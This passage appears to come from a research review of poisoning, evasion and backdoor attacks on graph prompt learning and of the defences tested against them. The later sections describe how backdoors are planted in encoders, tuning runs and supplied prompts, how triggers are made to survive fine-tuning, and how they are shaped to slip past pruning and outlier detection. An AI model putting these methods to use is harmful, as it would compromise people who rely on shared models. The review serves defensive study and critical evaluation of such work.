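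*Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) found that MetaAttack is biased, with its flips falling unevenly on labelled and unlabelled nodes. In *Prompt as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), Jia, Yu and colleagues point out that MetaAttack also assumes the victim trains a whole GNN, whereas a prompt user freezes the GNN and trains only the prompt. So their own attack, MetaGpro, uses a prompted model as the substitute. This worked better than a substitute GNN in 96% of their evaluations, and in most cases MetaGpro lowered accuracy by 2% to 20% more than the best earlier attacks. Song and colleagues' results with MetaAttack may therefore understate what an attacker could do if they knew the target used a prompt.

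### Projected gradient attacks

Zhang and colleagues study evasion instead of poisoning. Their attack, JointPGD (joint projected gradient descent), changes features and edges together:

1. Start with random feature noise between −ε and ε, and with a matrix B of zeros that will record how much each edge flip appears to raise the loss.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for the feature noise and for B.
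3. Move each number in the feature noise by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and add β times the gradient to B.
4. Cut any feature noise outside the range back to −ε or ε. In B, keep only as many of the largest entries as the edge budget allows, and set the others to zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. At the end, treat the entries of B as probabilities and draw the edges to flip at random.

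Step 4 projects the changes back into the permitted range. The trial also includes similar attacks that change only the features or only the edges. All the attacks use ten repetitions, with ε = 0.8 for features and a budget of 40% for edges.

The published settings limit the strength of the feature attack. The step size α is 0.01 on five data sets and 0.005 on two, so ten steps can change a feature value by at most 0.1. The initial random noise has an average size of 0.4. Most of the change is therefore random rather than adversarial, and a longer search with larger steps might do considerably more damage within the same budget.

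Edge changes and feature changes reach a GNN's first layer in a similar form. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, write this for a simple layer that computes AXW, where X holds the features, A the edges and W the learned weights:

- edge change: (A + ΔA)XW = AXW + ΔA·XW;
- feature change: A(X + ΔX)W = AXW + A·ΔX·W.

In both cases the layer's output is the original output plus a shift. Take the chain A–B–C with features 0, 2 and 10, and a layer that adds up the neighbours' features. Node A receives 2. A false edge between A and C raises this to 12. Raising B's feature from 2 to 12 would have the same effect on A, but would also change what C receives. So a prompt that alters only features might cancel the effect of a false edge. Both defence papers prove that such a prompt exists under certain assumptions, but the proofs do not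 show that training will find it.

### Ordinary graph prompts on a poisoned graph

Song and colleagues pre-trained a GNN on a clean graph and froze it. They then attacked the graph for the new task, tuned a prompt on five labelled nodes per class, and used it to classify other nodes in the attacked graph. On Cora, which has seven topics, this meant 35 labelled articles.

The table gives accuracy on Cora. The first four prompts used a GNN pre-trained with GraphCL, which trains the network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same graph. The GPPT prompt classifies a node by comparing it with a learned vector for each class. GraphPrompt and MultiGPrompt have their own pre-training methods.

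| Prompt | Clean | MetaAttack | DICE | Random | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPF | 54.06% | 33.83% | 27.62% | 29.43% | 15.92% |
| GPF-plus | 66.39% | 36.83% | 30.52% | 42.22% | 26.53% |
| All-in-one | 50.93% | 31.02% | 17.91% | 34.29% | 28.34% |
| GPPT | 45.24% | 20.86% | 24.04% | 19.50% | 27.71% |
| GraphPrompt | 57.68% | 34.06% | 36.01% | 42.68% | 35.19% |
| MultiGPrompt | 48.34% | 39.37% | 32.97% | 43.71% | 29.52% |

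GPF-plus was the most accurate on the clean graph but lost 45% of its score under MetaAttack. With more labelled nodes, ten per class, it still fell from 70.61% to 41.63%.

Random flips also did great damage. They had twice MetaAttack's budget, which probably makes up for much of the disadvantage of choosing flips at random. At these budgets, the experiment mostly measures how prompts cope with a badly corrupted graph rather than how they respond to changes in a few well-chosen edges.

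It also does not show how much of the damage comes from the prompt. The false edges can impair tuning, but they also distort the nodes that the tuned prompt is used to classify. Testing the poisoned prompt on the clean graph would separate these effects.

### Separate prompts for suspicious nodes

A prompt that suits an untouched node may be wrong for a node with false neighbours. GPromptShield's multi-defence prompt therefore looks for nodes that an attack has probably affected and adds a different learned vector for each sign of trouble:

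- **Few neighbours:** a node whose number of neighbours is below a cut-off gets the vector p(d).
- **Dissimilar neighbours:** a node gets p(s) if its features have a low average similarity to those of its neighbours. Attacks often connect unlike nodes, for instance an article on genetics and one on neural networks.
- **Suspicious edges:** detectors that have learned to tell adversarial edges from original ones examine the graph, and the nodes at both ends of a suspicious edge get p(o).

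If a node has several of these signs, the method combines the vectors using either a weighted average or self-attention, which calculates the weights from the vectors. Nodes with none of the signs get another learned vector.

Filtering by neighbour count can miss an attack that adds edges. In the chain A–B–C, a filter that flags nodes with fewer than two neighbours flags A and C. After the attacker adds the edge A–C, every node has two neighbours, and the filter flags none. The other two filters have to catch this case.

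Tuning minimises a loss with four parts:

L(task) + α·L(smooth) + β·L(KL) + γ·L(overlap).

L(task) is the ordinary classification loss. L(smooth) penalises large differences between the output vectors of nodes in the same neighbourhood. L(KL) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of suspicious nodes and those of the other nodes, so lowering it makes the model's outputs for suspicious nodes more like its outputs for the rest.

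L(overlap) keeps the defence vectors distinct unless their filters select the same nodes. For each pair of filters, the method divides the number of nodes that both select by the number that at least one selects. If one filter selects nodes 1, 2 and 3 and another selects 2, 3 and 4, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. The loss then pushes the dot product of the two vectors towards 0.5.

During tuning, the method also prunes an edge from a training neighbourhood if the current output vectors of its two nodes are not similar enough. These vectors change as the prompt improves, so the set of removed edges changes too. Pruning can remove false edges, but also true edges between unlike nodes.

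Song and colleagues removed three defence vectors and three extra losses, one at a time, to measure the effect of each. Removing p(s) had the clearest effect, lowering accuracy under MetaAttack by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points in four tests. Removing p(d) raised accuracy in one of these tests, from 60.12% to 62.31%. Most of the other effects were small and are hard to separate from ordinary variation because the results have no error bars. The researchers did not test the removal of edge pruning, so its contribution is unknown.

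### Labels from a model that ignores edges

GPromptShield's other defence changes the labels used to train the prompt but not the prompt's design. All the attacks in the trial alter edges but not node features, so false edges don't affect a classifier that uses only the features, either during training or in use.

The method trains such a classifier, a small neural network, on the few labelled nodes. It then applies the network to unlabelled nodes and keeps the most confident predictions for each class. These predictions, called pseudo-labels, become extra examples for tuning any kind of graph prompt. The extra examples reduce the influence of a few labelled nodes with false neighbours.

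The next table compares both defences with GPF-plus on clean graphs and under MetaAttack. GraphMAE is a pre-training method that hides node features and trains the GNN to reconstruct them. Citeseer and Cora-ML are also citation networks.

| Pre-training and graph | GPF-plus, clean | GPF-plus, attacked | Multi-defence, clean | Multi-defence, attacked | Pseudo-labels, clean | Pseudo-labels, attacked |
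|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCL, Cora | 66.39% | 36.83% | 49.39% | 48.06% | 57.82% | 58.82% |
| GraphCL, Citeseer | 66.19% | 45.30% | 54.86% | 53.69% | 52.08% | 50.80% |
| GraphCL, Cora-ML | 71.30% | 35.43% | 67.45% | 52.84% | 70.34% | 60.53% |
| GraphMAE, Cora | 63.40% | 39.46% | 62.49% | 62.49% | 68.93% | 68.30% |
| GraphMAE, Citeseer | 75.16% | 51.87% | 62.87% | 58.81% | 59.72% | 60.63% |
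| GraphMAE, Cora-ML | 70.26% | 22.62% | 65.45% | 68.37% | 75.90% | 57.85% |

Both defences help on attacked graphs. Across all four attacks, the pseudo-label method beat every existing prompt in all 24 tests, and the multi-defence prompt did so in 23.

The multi-defence prompt was less accurate than GPF-plus on all six clean graphs, by 0.9 to 17 points, and the pseudo-label method was less accurate than GPF-plus on four of them. Song and colleagues nevertheless say that their prompts do not sacrifice too much clean accuracy.

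Whether these defences are worth the accuracy they lose on clean graphs depends on how common attacks are. On Cora with GraphCL, the multi-defence prompt loses 17.0 points on a clean graph and gains 11.2 under MetaAttack, so it raises average accuracy only when more than 60% of graphs carry an attack of this size (17.0 ÷ (17.0 + 11.2)). The pseudo-label method loses 8.6 points and gains 22.0, so it raises average accuracy when more than 28% of graphs are attacked.

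They also report that their prompts' accuracy generally stays within 10% of the clean score. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in 10 of the 24 tests for the multi-defence prompt and in 5 for the pseudo-label method. The largest drop was 22.5 points, for the pseudo-label method on Cora-ML under the DICE attack.

The tables do not include the feature-only classifier alone. Edge attacks would not change its accuracy, so it might explain much of the pseudo-label method's stability. If it alone scored about 60% on Cora, a user who expected false edges could use it instead of a graph prompt. The pseudo-label method would also lose its main advantage if the attacker changed features.

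### Graphs built against other defences

The term "adaptive attack" in GPromptShield's results is misleading because the attacks were designed for other defences. The graphs come from *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023), which attacked seven popular GNN defences with methods designed for each one. Under these attacks, most of the defences did no better than an undefended model, or only marginally better. The researchers published the altered graphs as a quick test for other models and described the test as a "first glance" at robustness.

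Song and colleagues used graphs built to defeat four of these defences: GCNSVD, GRAND, GNNGuard and GCNJaccard. The attacks were adaptive against those methods, but their designers knew nothing of GPromptShield, so for a graph prompt they are attacks transferred from other targets.

On Cora-ML with GraphMAE, the pseudo-label method scored between 63.17% and 66.17% on the four kinds of graph, and the multi-defence prompt between 45.60% and 54.60%. GPF-plus scored between 30.75% and 48.48%. With GraphCL, however, the multi-defence prompt scored lower than GPF-plus on the graphs built against GCNSVD (47.85% versus 52.29%).

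Song and colleagues explain how a real adaptive attack could work. If a defence detects adversarial edges by a particular property, the attacker can search only for edges without it. To get past the similarity filter, an attacker could connect articles with similar words but different topics. The detectors for suspicious edges are meant to avoid this weakness by learning what to look for, but nobody has attacked them as part of GPromptShield.

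### Training a prompt on attacked molecules

Zhang and colleagues criticise GPromptShield because its rules for spotting attacks are set by hand and cover only edges. AGP has no such rules. It uses adversarial training, with JointPGD generating new attacks in each round:

minimise over P the maximum of L(f(X + E(x), A + E(a); P), Y).

Here P is the prompt, Y contains the correct answers, and E(x) and E(a) are the permitted changes to features and edges. The pre-trained GNN stays frozen, but a small classifier on top of it is trained along with the prompt.

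AGP adds a prompt to every node at the input of each of the GNN's five layers. A small network calculates the prompt from the node's current vector by compressing its 300 numbers to 64 and expanding them again. As in GPF-plus, an attack on a node's features therefore also changes its prompt, but AGP's training includes such attacks.

The loss has three parts:

L = L(attacked) + γ·L(clean) + η·L(consistency).

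L(attacked) and L(clean) penalise wrong answers on the attacked and original graphs. L(consistency) penalises differences between the model's predictions for the two versions. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.3 and η to 0.6, but their step-by-step algorithm swaps the two weights, so it is unclear which term received 0.6. Training starts with 30 epochs on clean data.

The trial tested a GNN pre-trained on two million molecules on seven data sets covering properties such as toxicity, side effects and biological activity. The score is ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, given here on a scale from 0 to 100, where guessing scores 50.

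On the BACE data set, training on clean molecules alone gave 81.46 on clean data and 54.52 under attack. Adding L(attacked) lowered the clean score to 80.32 but raised the score under attack to 72.71. Adding the consistency term as a third loss raised both scores, to 82.86 on clean data and 78.12 under attack, which it did not do in Yang and Liu's trial. The 30 epochs of clean training may help, because the prompt already gives sensible answers when the consistency term is introduced, but Zhang and colleagues did not test training without those epochs.

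The next table gives averages over the seven data sets. BitFit trains only the constants that each layer adds to its output, and AdapterGNN inserts small trainable networks into the GNN.

| Method | Share of parameters trained | Clean | Edge attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 71.91 | 64.37 | 57.36 |
| BitFit | 0.2% | 71.08 | 64.23 | 53.69 |
| GPF | 0.01% | 71.43 | 64.44 | 53.56 |
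| LoRA | 5.0% | 71.76 | 64.75 | 55.69 |
| AdapterGNN | 5.7% | 72.21 | 65.07 | 58.45 |
| AGP | 2.6% | 73.3 | 72.38 | 68.93 |

AGP beat the next best method by 7.3 points under edge attack and 10.5 under combined attack, and its scores on clean data did not drop. It also scored highest under feature attack, reaching 75.60 on the HIV data set, for example, compared with 66.88 for full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacked molecules act as extra training examples, which would explain the higher clean scores.

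AGP was the only method in the table with adversarial training, so the comparison does not establish that a prompt is the best way to get this robustness. The same training might help LoRA or full fine-tuning as much, or more. When Zhang and colleagues cut the prompt's capacity by compressing each node's vector to a single number instead of 64, AGP still beat full fine-tuning on BACE and Tox21, which suggests that the training contributes more than the details of the prompt.

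The test is stricter than GPromptShield's in one respect, because JointPGD follows the gradients of the prompted model itself, so the attack is adapted to the defence. But AGP had a separate version for each type of attack, and each version appears to have been tested on the same type it was trained against. Testing a model trained against edge flips on feature noise would show whether the robustness extends to an unfamiliar attack. A user who does not know which attack to expect would presumably choose the version trained on both.

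### GPF compared with full fine-tuning

GPF and full fine-tuning had almost the same average score on clean molecules, which makes their scores under attack easy to compare.

| Method | Clean | Feature attack | Edge attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 71.91 | 62.67 | 64.37 | 57.36 |
| GPF | 71.43 | 56.49 | 64.44 | 53.56 |

Under edge attack, GPF and full fine-tuning differed by 0.07 points, far less than the variation between training runs. Under feature attack, GPF scored 6.2 points lower than full fine-tuning. GPF lost 70% of its clean-data lead over the chance score of 50, while full fine-tuning lost 42%. On BACE, GPF fell to 48.53, no better than guessing.

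Results from the other methods suggest that the number of trained parameters matters under feature attack. BitFit, which also trains very few parameters, averaged 56.25, LoRA 59.35 and AdapterGNN 62.47. One possible reason is that a frozen GNN cannot learn to rely less on features that noise easily disturbs. Another is that full fine-tuning may enlarge the vectors inside the model, which would make the noise matter less because its limit of 0.8 is the same for every method. The trial does not distinguish between these explanations.

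For text, Raman and colleagues found prompt-based fine-tuning more robust than conventional fine-tuning, but both methods trained all of the model's weights. GPF is closer to a soft prompt on a frozen language model. Prefixes also did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on adversarial text.

There is no matching comparison for graphs with few labels. On clean Cora with five labelled nodes per class, Song and colleagues report 42.73% accuracy for full fine-tuning and 70.55% for GPF-plus. They did not include full fine-tuning in the attack tests, so it is unclear whether full fine-tuning would also have been less accurate than GPF-plus on the poisoned graph.

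### Why the two defences have no common ranking

On Cora with GraphMAE, GPromptShield's pseudo-label method scored 68.30 under MetaAttack. AGP scored 68.93 on molecules under combined attack, but the similarity between the two scores is a coincidence.

| | GPromptShield | AGP |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Topic of an article in a citation network | Property of a whole molecule |
| When the attacker acts | Before tuning | After tuning |
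| What the attacker changes | Edges | Features, edges or both |
| What the attack is based on | Labels, a substitute GNN or another defence | The prompted model itself |
| Training data | 5 or 10 labelled nodes per class | Data sets of 1,427 to 41,127 molecules in total |
| Score | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |

An accuracy of 68.30% on seven topics is far above the 14% expected from random guessing, whereas 68.93 is on a scale where guessing gives 50. Converting the scores to a common scale would not make them comparable, because the attacks also differ. AGP needs clean examples to generate the attacked ones it trains on. In Song and colleagues' setting, the tuning graph is already corrupted, so AGP would learn from the false edges as if they were correct. GPromptShield's filters were not designed for feature noise.

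Zhang and colleagues cite GPromptShield but did not test it. A useful comparison would test both defences on the same graphs, with the attack made before tuning in one run and after tuning in another, and would include GPF with adversarial training.

### Whether the altered graph still has the same answer

People can read an altered review and judge whether it is still negative, but they can't easily inspect a network of thousands of nodes. So researchers usually limit the number of changed edges and assume that the correct labels stay the same. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on artificial graphs generated by known rules.

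In these graphs, two nodes share an edge with probability p if they belong to the same class and q if they don't. Because the researchers know p, q and how the features are generated, they can calculate the most likely class for any node before and after an attack.

This example ignores the features and the missing edges. If p is four times q, each neighbour from class X multiplies the odds of X by four, and each neighbour from class Y divides them by four. A node with two neighbours from X has odds of 16 to 1 in favour of X. If an attacker adds three neighbours from Y, the odds become 16/64, or 4 to 1 in favour of Y. Y is then the correct prediction given the graph, but an ordinary robustness test would count it as an error.

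Gosch and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of failure. An adversarial example changes the model's answer but not the most likely class, and an over-robust example does the reverse. For most nodes in their experiments, common perturbation budgets allowed many graphs in which the most likely class had changed. Many nodes have few neighbours, so even a small budget can replace most of a neighbourhood. Every GNN they tested was over-robust, and this accounted for a considerable part of the robustness measured by conventional tests.

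Preserving general properties of the graph does not solve the problem. Gosch and colleagues point out that repeatedly swapping the ends of two edges could rewire an entire graph without changing any node's number of neighbours.

In Song and colleagues' experiments on Cora, where an article has about four neighbours on average, a 50% budget amounts to about two changes per article. An article's real topic does not depend on these edges, so its label is still correct after the attack. But the graph may now contain more evidence for the wrong topic than for the right one, and a model that uses this evidence sensibly may give the wrong answer.

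The problem is worse for molecules because the edges are bonds, which define the compound. The average BACE molecule has 34 atoms and 37 bonds, so a 40% budget allows about 15 bonds to be added or removed. The average Tox21 molecule has 19 bonds, so the same budget allows about eight changes. The altered graph may represent a different compound with different properties or a chemically impossible one, for instance with too many bonds on a carbon atom, but it keeps the original molecule's label. Zhang and colleagues do not report checking whether the altered molecules are possible or whether their labels still apply.

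The original label is correct if the false bonds are errors in the record of a known molecule. Zhang and colleagues mention human error and faulty data processing as sources of noise. But with 40% of the bonds wrong, a chemist might not be able to tell which molecule the record was meant to describe. If someone submits the altered graph as a new molecule, the correct label is that molecule's own property, which nobody has measured.

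Adding feature noise to the numbers that represent an atom will usually produce a vector that matches no atom, because there is no element between carbon and nitrogen, for example. A person who can only submit molecules to a model could not carry out this attack.

AGP's high scores under edge attack may therefore partly reflect over-robustness. On the HIV data set, the version trained against edge flips scored 77.47 on clean molecules and 79.55 on attacked ones. The difference may be chance, or the model may have learned to rely little on bonds. The attack may also leak the correct label, because JointPGD uses that label to choose its flips, and a model trained on them might learn to infer it. Testing AGP with flips chosen without the label would rule this out. Testing it on pairs of real molecules that differ by a few bonds and have different measured properties would show whether it still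 responds to changes that matter.

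## Backdoor experiments on graph prompts

A backdoored model works normally until a trigger appears, then predicts the label the attacker chose, whereas MetaAttack and similar edge attacks lower a model's accuracy across a whole graph. In a graph, the trigger is usually a small subgraph that the attacker attaches to the node they want misclassified. For example, a fraudster might open three fake accounts and connect one of them to a real account.

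### Prompts and triggers as the same kind of object

Tuning a graph prompt p means minimising the average of L(f(G + p), y), where f is the frozen GNN with its output layer, G is a node's neighbourhood and y is the correct label. An attacker can use the same training method to make a trigger δ, by minimising L(f(G + p + δ), t), where t is the label they want. The trigger is trained towards a different label, and it goes only on inputs the attacker chooses, while the prompt goes on every input.

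In the chain A–B–C with features 0, 2 and 10 and the GPF prompt p = 1, one round of averaging gives the nodes the values 2, 5 and 7. If the output layer labels values above 6 "honest" and the rest "fraud", A is labelled "fraud". An attacker who joins a new node with the value 15 to A raises A's average to (1 + 3 + 15)/3, or about 6.3, which changes its label to "honest". B and C keep their values in that round.

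This trigger works without a backdoor, but it is easy to spot because 15 is far from the surrounding values. An attacker who plants a backdoor trains part of the system to react strongly to a trigger that looks ordinary.

In *Krait*, Song, Singh and Palanisamy (2024) tested whether backdoored prompts detectably change a graph by comparing each node's features with those of its neighbours before and after tuning. A clean prompt slightly lowered the similarity within neighbourhoods, and a backdoored prompt had much the same effect, so a detector that looks for this change would also flag clean prompts. For this test, they gave false labels to half of the training nodes in one class, far more than in their main experiments.

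### Where the attacker plants the backdoor

The attacks differ mainly in which part of the system the attacker controls. *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian et al., 2024) presents CrossBA, which plants the backdoor in the encoder, the pre-trained GNN that turns a graph into vectors. Krait plants it during prompt tuning. *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2024) presents TGPA, which hides the backdoor in a finished prompt that the attacker supplies to others. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (Xue, Lai et al., 2025) presents DTGBA, which does the same for graphs whose nodes contain text.

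| Attack | What the attacker controls | What stays out of the attacker's reach |
|---|---|---|
| CrossBA | All of pre-training | The later task, its data and its prompt |
| Krait | The task's graph, the tuning loss, the triggers | Pre-training and the encoder's parameters |
| TGPA | The prompt, the output layer, a private altered graph | The encoder's parameters, later tuning by the user |
| DTGBA | The prompt, the raw text of inputs, added nodes | The encoder's parameters, the conversion of text into features |

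All four attackers must also be able to add the trigger to the graph when the model is in use.

### CrossBA and the encoder

CrossBA's trigger has three nodes, all joined to one another, and a single edge connects it to the target graph. The attacker first pre-trains a clean encoder, then alternates between adjusting the trigger's features and adjusting a backdoored copy of the encoder. Besides the ordinary pre-training loss, the objective has four aims:

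- give any graph with the trigger nearly the same vector as the trigger alone;
- keep that vector far from the vector of the same graph without the trigger;
- keep the vectors of clean graphs close to those from the clean encoder;
- make the trigger's features resemble those of the node it attaches to.

The attacker doesn't know which labels a later user will choose, so the trigger leads to whichever label its vector falls under. In the fraud example, that label could be "fraud", which would be useless to the fraudster. Xu and colleagues had the same problem with planted text backdoors and used several triggers with opposite target vectors, whereas CrossBA has only one trigger.

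Lyu and colleagues tested the attack on two citation networks, two networks of Amazon products and ENZYMES, a set of protein graphs. The next table covers encoders pre-trained on one of the product networks and prompts tuned for citation networks. GAT and GT are types of GNN. The success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the same label as the trigger's vector.

| Prompt and GNN | Cora, clean encoder | Cora, backdoored | Success | CiteSeer, clean encoder | CiteSeer, backdoored | Success |
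|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-in-one, GAT | 58% | 73% | 100% | 74% | 76% | 100% |
| All-in-one, GT | 73% | 73% | 100% | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| GraphPrompt, GAT | 68% | 70% | 100% | 72% | 76% | 100% |
| GraphPrompt, GT | 71% | 72% | 99% | 79% | 79% | 99% |

In these tests, the backdoor survives when the user does ordinary prompt tuning on clean data. Lyu and colleagues report attack success rates above 87% across all the tests, with clean accuracy falling by at most six percentage points.

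In the first row, the backdoored encoder was 15 points more accurate on Cora than the clean one. The backdoor is unlikely to have caused this. The encoder's extra training may have helped, or accuracy may vary a lot between runs, in which case the smaller differences mean little.

Lyu and colleagues also argue that prompting itself helps the backdoor spread, because a prompt makes the new data look more like the pre-training data on which the backdoor was trained to the encoder. Their proof concerns an upper bound on the backdoor's loss, and lowering that bound does not guarantee a lower loss. The number of prompt tokens made little difference to the attack's success. Comparing the results with those of the same encoder without a prompt would test the argument more directly.

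### Krait and the tuning run

Krait's attacker gives false labels to a few training nodes and attaches triggers to them. To pick these nodes before any training, Krait looks for nodes whose neighbours mostly share some other label:

score = (1 − share of neighbours with the node's own label) × sum over all labels of |share of neighbours with that label − 1/number of labels|.

Suppose there are three labels, X, Y and Z, and a node labelled X has four neighbours. If all four are labelled Y, the score is 1 × (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3), or 1.33. If two are X, one is Y and one is Z, the score is 0.5 × (1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12), or 0.17. If all four are X, the score is 0.

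Krait then uses prompt tuning to make the trigger. In Invoke, the attacker tunes a separate prompt on mislabelled nodes in advance and uses it as a fixed trigger. In Interact and Modify, the trigger and the benign prompt are trained together, with the trigger added before the prompt in Interact and after it in Modify. An extra loss term pulls the vectors of the altered nodes towards the average vector of the target label and away from that of their original one.

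Song and colleagues attacked All-in-one in three settings, with the encoder transferred from CiteSeer to Cora, from a network of physics authors to CiteSeer, and from the same network to Amazon computer products. The table gives the range of success rates across the three, measured as the share of triggered nodes that receive the intended wrong label.

| Trigger method | One label to one other | All labels to one | Each label to the next |
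|---|---|---|---|
| Invoke | 99.5–100% | 100% | 6.7–25.3% |
| Interact | 31.1–62.2% | 99.8–100% | 17.3–31.8% |
| Modify | 38.1–59.6% | 99.6–100% | 16.1–31.9% |

The attacker altered between 0.15% and 2% of the training nodes. On Cora, the attack from one label to another required altering only two nodes, and clean accuracy was about 87%. The attack in the last column did poorly because one universal trigger had to produce a different label for each class.

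The node score contributed less than the loss term. Without the loss term, choosing nodes by the score gave a lower success rate than choosing them at random in 17 of 27 comparisons. The loss term made a large difference in some cases. With Invoke on the product network, for example, adding it raised the success rate from 43.2% to 99.5% for the attack from one label to another.

In a black-box version, the attacker can't change the loss or see intermediate results, and prepares the trigger on their own copy of All-in-one. When the copy used the same type of GNN as the victim and the attacker altered more nodes, the attack from one label to another still succeeded on all triggered Cora nodes. With two other types of GNN, it succeeded on only 41.3% and 26.7% of them. An attacker without inside knowledge would therefore have to guess the victim's type of GNN.

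### What low clean accuracy does to a success rate

A backdoor only has to distinguish inputs with a trigger from inputs without one, which is much easier than the user's task. The attack success rate can therefore be high even when the prompt has learned almost nothing about that task.

Song and colleagues report an example in their preliminary tests. An honest prompt on an encoder transferred from the product network to Cora had an accuracy of 30.15%, and the backdoored version had a success rate of 100%. The honest prompt's F1 score, an average over labels that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 6.62%. A model that gave every node the same one of Cora's seven labels, and was right 30.15% of the time, would have exactly this score:

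(1/7) × (2 × 0.3015)/(1 + 0.3015) = 0.0662.

The prompt had evidently failed to learn the task. A 100% success rate on this transfer shows that the trigger controls the output, but not that an attacker can backdoor a useful model unnoticed.

A rival attack tested by Lyu and colleagues succeeded on all triggered Cora inputs, but it also ruined the model's performance on clean ones. Clean accuracy with All-in-one was 18%, compared with 58% for a clean encoder, so any accuracy test would have revealed the damage.

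The same caution applies to a cross-paradigm attack from October 2025, which uses promptable subgraphs as triggers. Its success rate was 73.8% to 95.5% on three prompt methods, but their clean accuracy was only 32.5% to 36.2%. Some of the misclassified inputs may have received the attacker's label without any trigger. If 40% of inputs did, for example, a success rate of 73.8% would be a gain of only 33.8 points. Low accuracy also makes it harder to tell whether the attack is stealthy, since the models have little accuracy to lose, and it gives users little reason to adopt them.

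### TGPA and supplied prompts

In TGPA, the attacker downloads a clean encoder, trains a prompt and an output layer for a task, and offers both to other people. The attacker never shares the altered training graph, so they can put triggers on as many nodes as they like. A small network generates a different trigger for each target node.

A user may go on training what they received, which could erase the backdoor. Lin and colleagues therefore use adversarial training on the attacker's behalf. They minimise

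L(clean; p) + λ · [maximum of L(backdoor; p + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε],

where δ is here a shift of the prompt rather than a trigger. The backdoor has to work even after the most damaging small change to the prompt, so it should also survive the changes that further tuning makes. Defences such as AGP use the same kind of formula, but they apply the shift to the input.

The main experiments used three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed), 100 labelled nodes per class and three prompt methods. Between 70.8% and 100% of target nodes received the attacker's label. Clean accuracy was at most three percentage points lower than with a prompt without a backdoor. Older graph backdoors, which Lin and colleagues adapted by retraining only the output layer, succeeded on 1.0% to 63.6% of target nodes.

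The next table gives success rates for the GraphPrompt method under different kinds of further training by the user, always on clean data.

| Data set | As supplied | User fine-tunes the output layer | The same, without the adversarial term | User trains a new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.3% | 76.3% | 41.0% | 81.0% |
| Citeseer | 94.2% | 78.1% | 45.2% | 87.5% |
| Pubmed | 88.3% | 74.6% | 37.6% | 81.0% |

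Lin and colleagues state that fine-tuning the output layer reduces the attack's success by less than 5%, but their figures show a fall of about 14 to 16 points. The attack still works on three quarters of the targets after fine-tuning, and the adversarial term accounts for much of this persistence.

The last column shows that the backdoor does not depend on the attacker's output layer. The prompt and the trigger together must move a node's vector to where even an honestly trained layer gives the wrong label. When Lin and colleagues replaced the Trojan prompt with a clean one plus random noise, the attack succeeded considerably less often, so the trigger alone does not explain the result.

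Fine-tuning also lowered the accuracy of a prompt with no backdoor on Cora, from 73.7% to 67.6%. A user who checked accuracy would probably go back to the supplied prompt, in which any backdoor would be stronger than after fine-tuning.

### DTGBA and graphs with text

Some newer graph models combine a GNN with a language model. DTGBA's main target, GraphCLIP, converts the text at each node into features, and a graph encoder then computes a vector for the node's neighbourhood. The language model computes a vector for a written description of each label, and GraphCLIP predicts the label whose vector is closest to the neighbourhood's. The prompt has the same form as in GPF.

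Most graph triggers require the attacker to set these features directly, which an attacker who can only submit text can't do. Xue and colleagues therefore use two triggers at once. A language model rewrites the target node's text, following instructions modelled on PromptAttack, and a trained network chooses extra nodes to attach. These nodes carry real texts from the same graph, so their wording is not unusual. The attacker trains the prompt and this network in turn.

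| Data set, five examples per class | Clean accuracy, honest prompt | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Success, three added nodes | Success, one added node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 70.66% | about 69% | 94.35% | 84.43% |
| CiteSeer | 71.75% | about 70% | 93.94% | 79.11% |

Three older attacks had success rates of 66% to 71% on Cora with three added nodes and lowered clean accuracy to between 38% and 57%. The comparison favours DTGBA because, unlike them, it can rewrite the target's text, which the model classifies.

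This access also means that the correct label may change. Xue and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often when more of the rewritten texts looked like the target class to the language model. An article on genetic algorithms that has been rewritten to resemble one on neural networks may reasonably be labeled as neural networks. Human labels for the rewritten texts would show how often the correct label changes. Running the same texts through a prompt without the backdoor would separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the rewriting.

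### Defences against graph backdoors

**Edge pruning** removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, on the assumption that a trigger does not resemble its surroundings. Lyu and colleagues tested a version that also discards small fragments cut off by the pruning. CrossBA's success rate stayed above 70% in every setting. When the encoder came from a different domain, it stayed above 90%, while the competing attacks fell below 50%. CrossBA resists pruning because its training makes the trigger's features resemble those of the node it attaches to. Without that part of the training objective, its success rate under pruning was significantly lower. Training triggers this way would probably also weaken GPromptShield's similarity filter.

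Song and colleagues argue that GNNGuard, a similar pruning defence, would fail against Krait, partly because it is slow, but they did not run it. They reject two further defences, which search for triggers or take a vote over many sampled subgraphs, mainly because of the computation required. Slowness and heavy computation are practical objections, but they do not show that a defence would miss the backdoor.

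Filtering and noise did not help against the Krait attack on Cora. One defence simplified each neighbourhood's adjacency matrix to remove irregular edges, and two others added random noise to the features or to the final vectors. Versions of Krait that had succeeded on every triggered node still did, and the success rates of weaker versions rose or fell by a few points. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points, so the defences may have been too mild to have much effect, and the tests do not show what stronger settings would do.

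Outlier detection is more likely to work when a defender can see the vectors inside the model. In Song and colleagues' plots, triggered nodes tended to cluster at the edges of classes. The model was also unusually confident about them, but nearly as confident about most clean nodes, so a filter based on confidence alone would reject many clean nodes too. The attackers anticipate such checks. Krait's loss draws triggered nodes towards the centre of the target class, CrossBA optimises the trigger instead of choosing an extreme target vector, and DTGBA uses existing texts.

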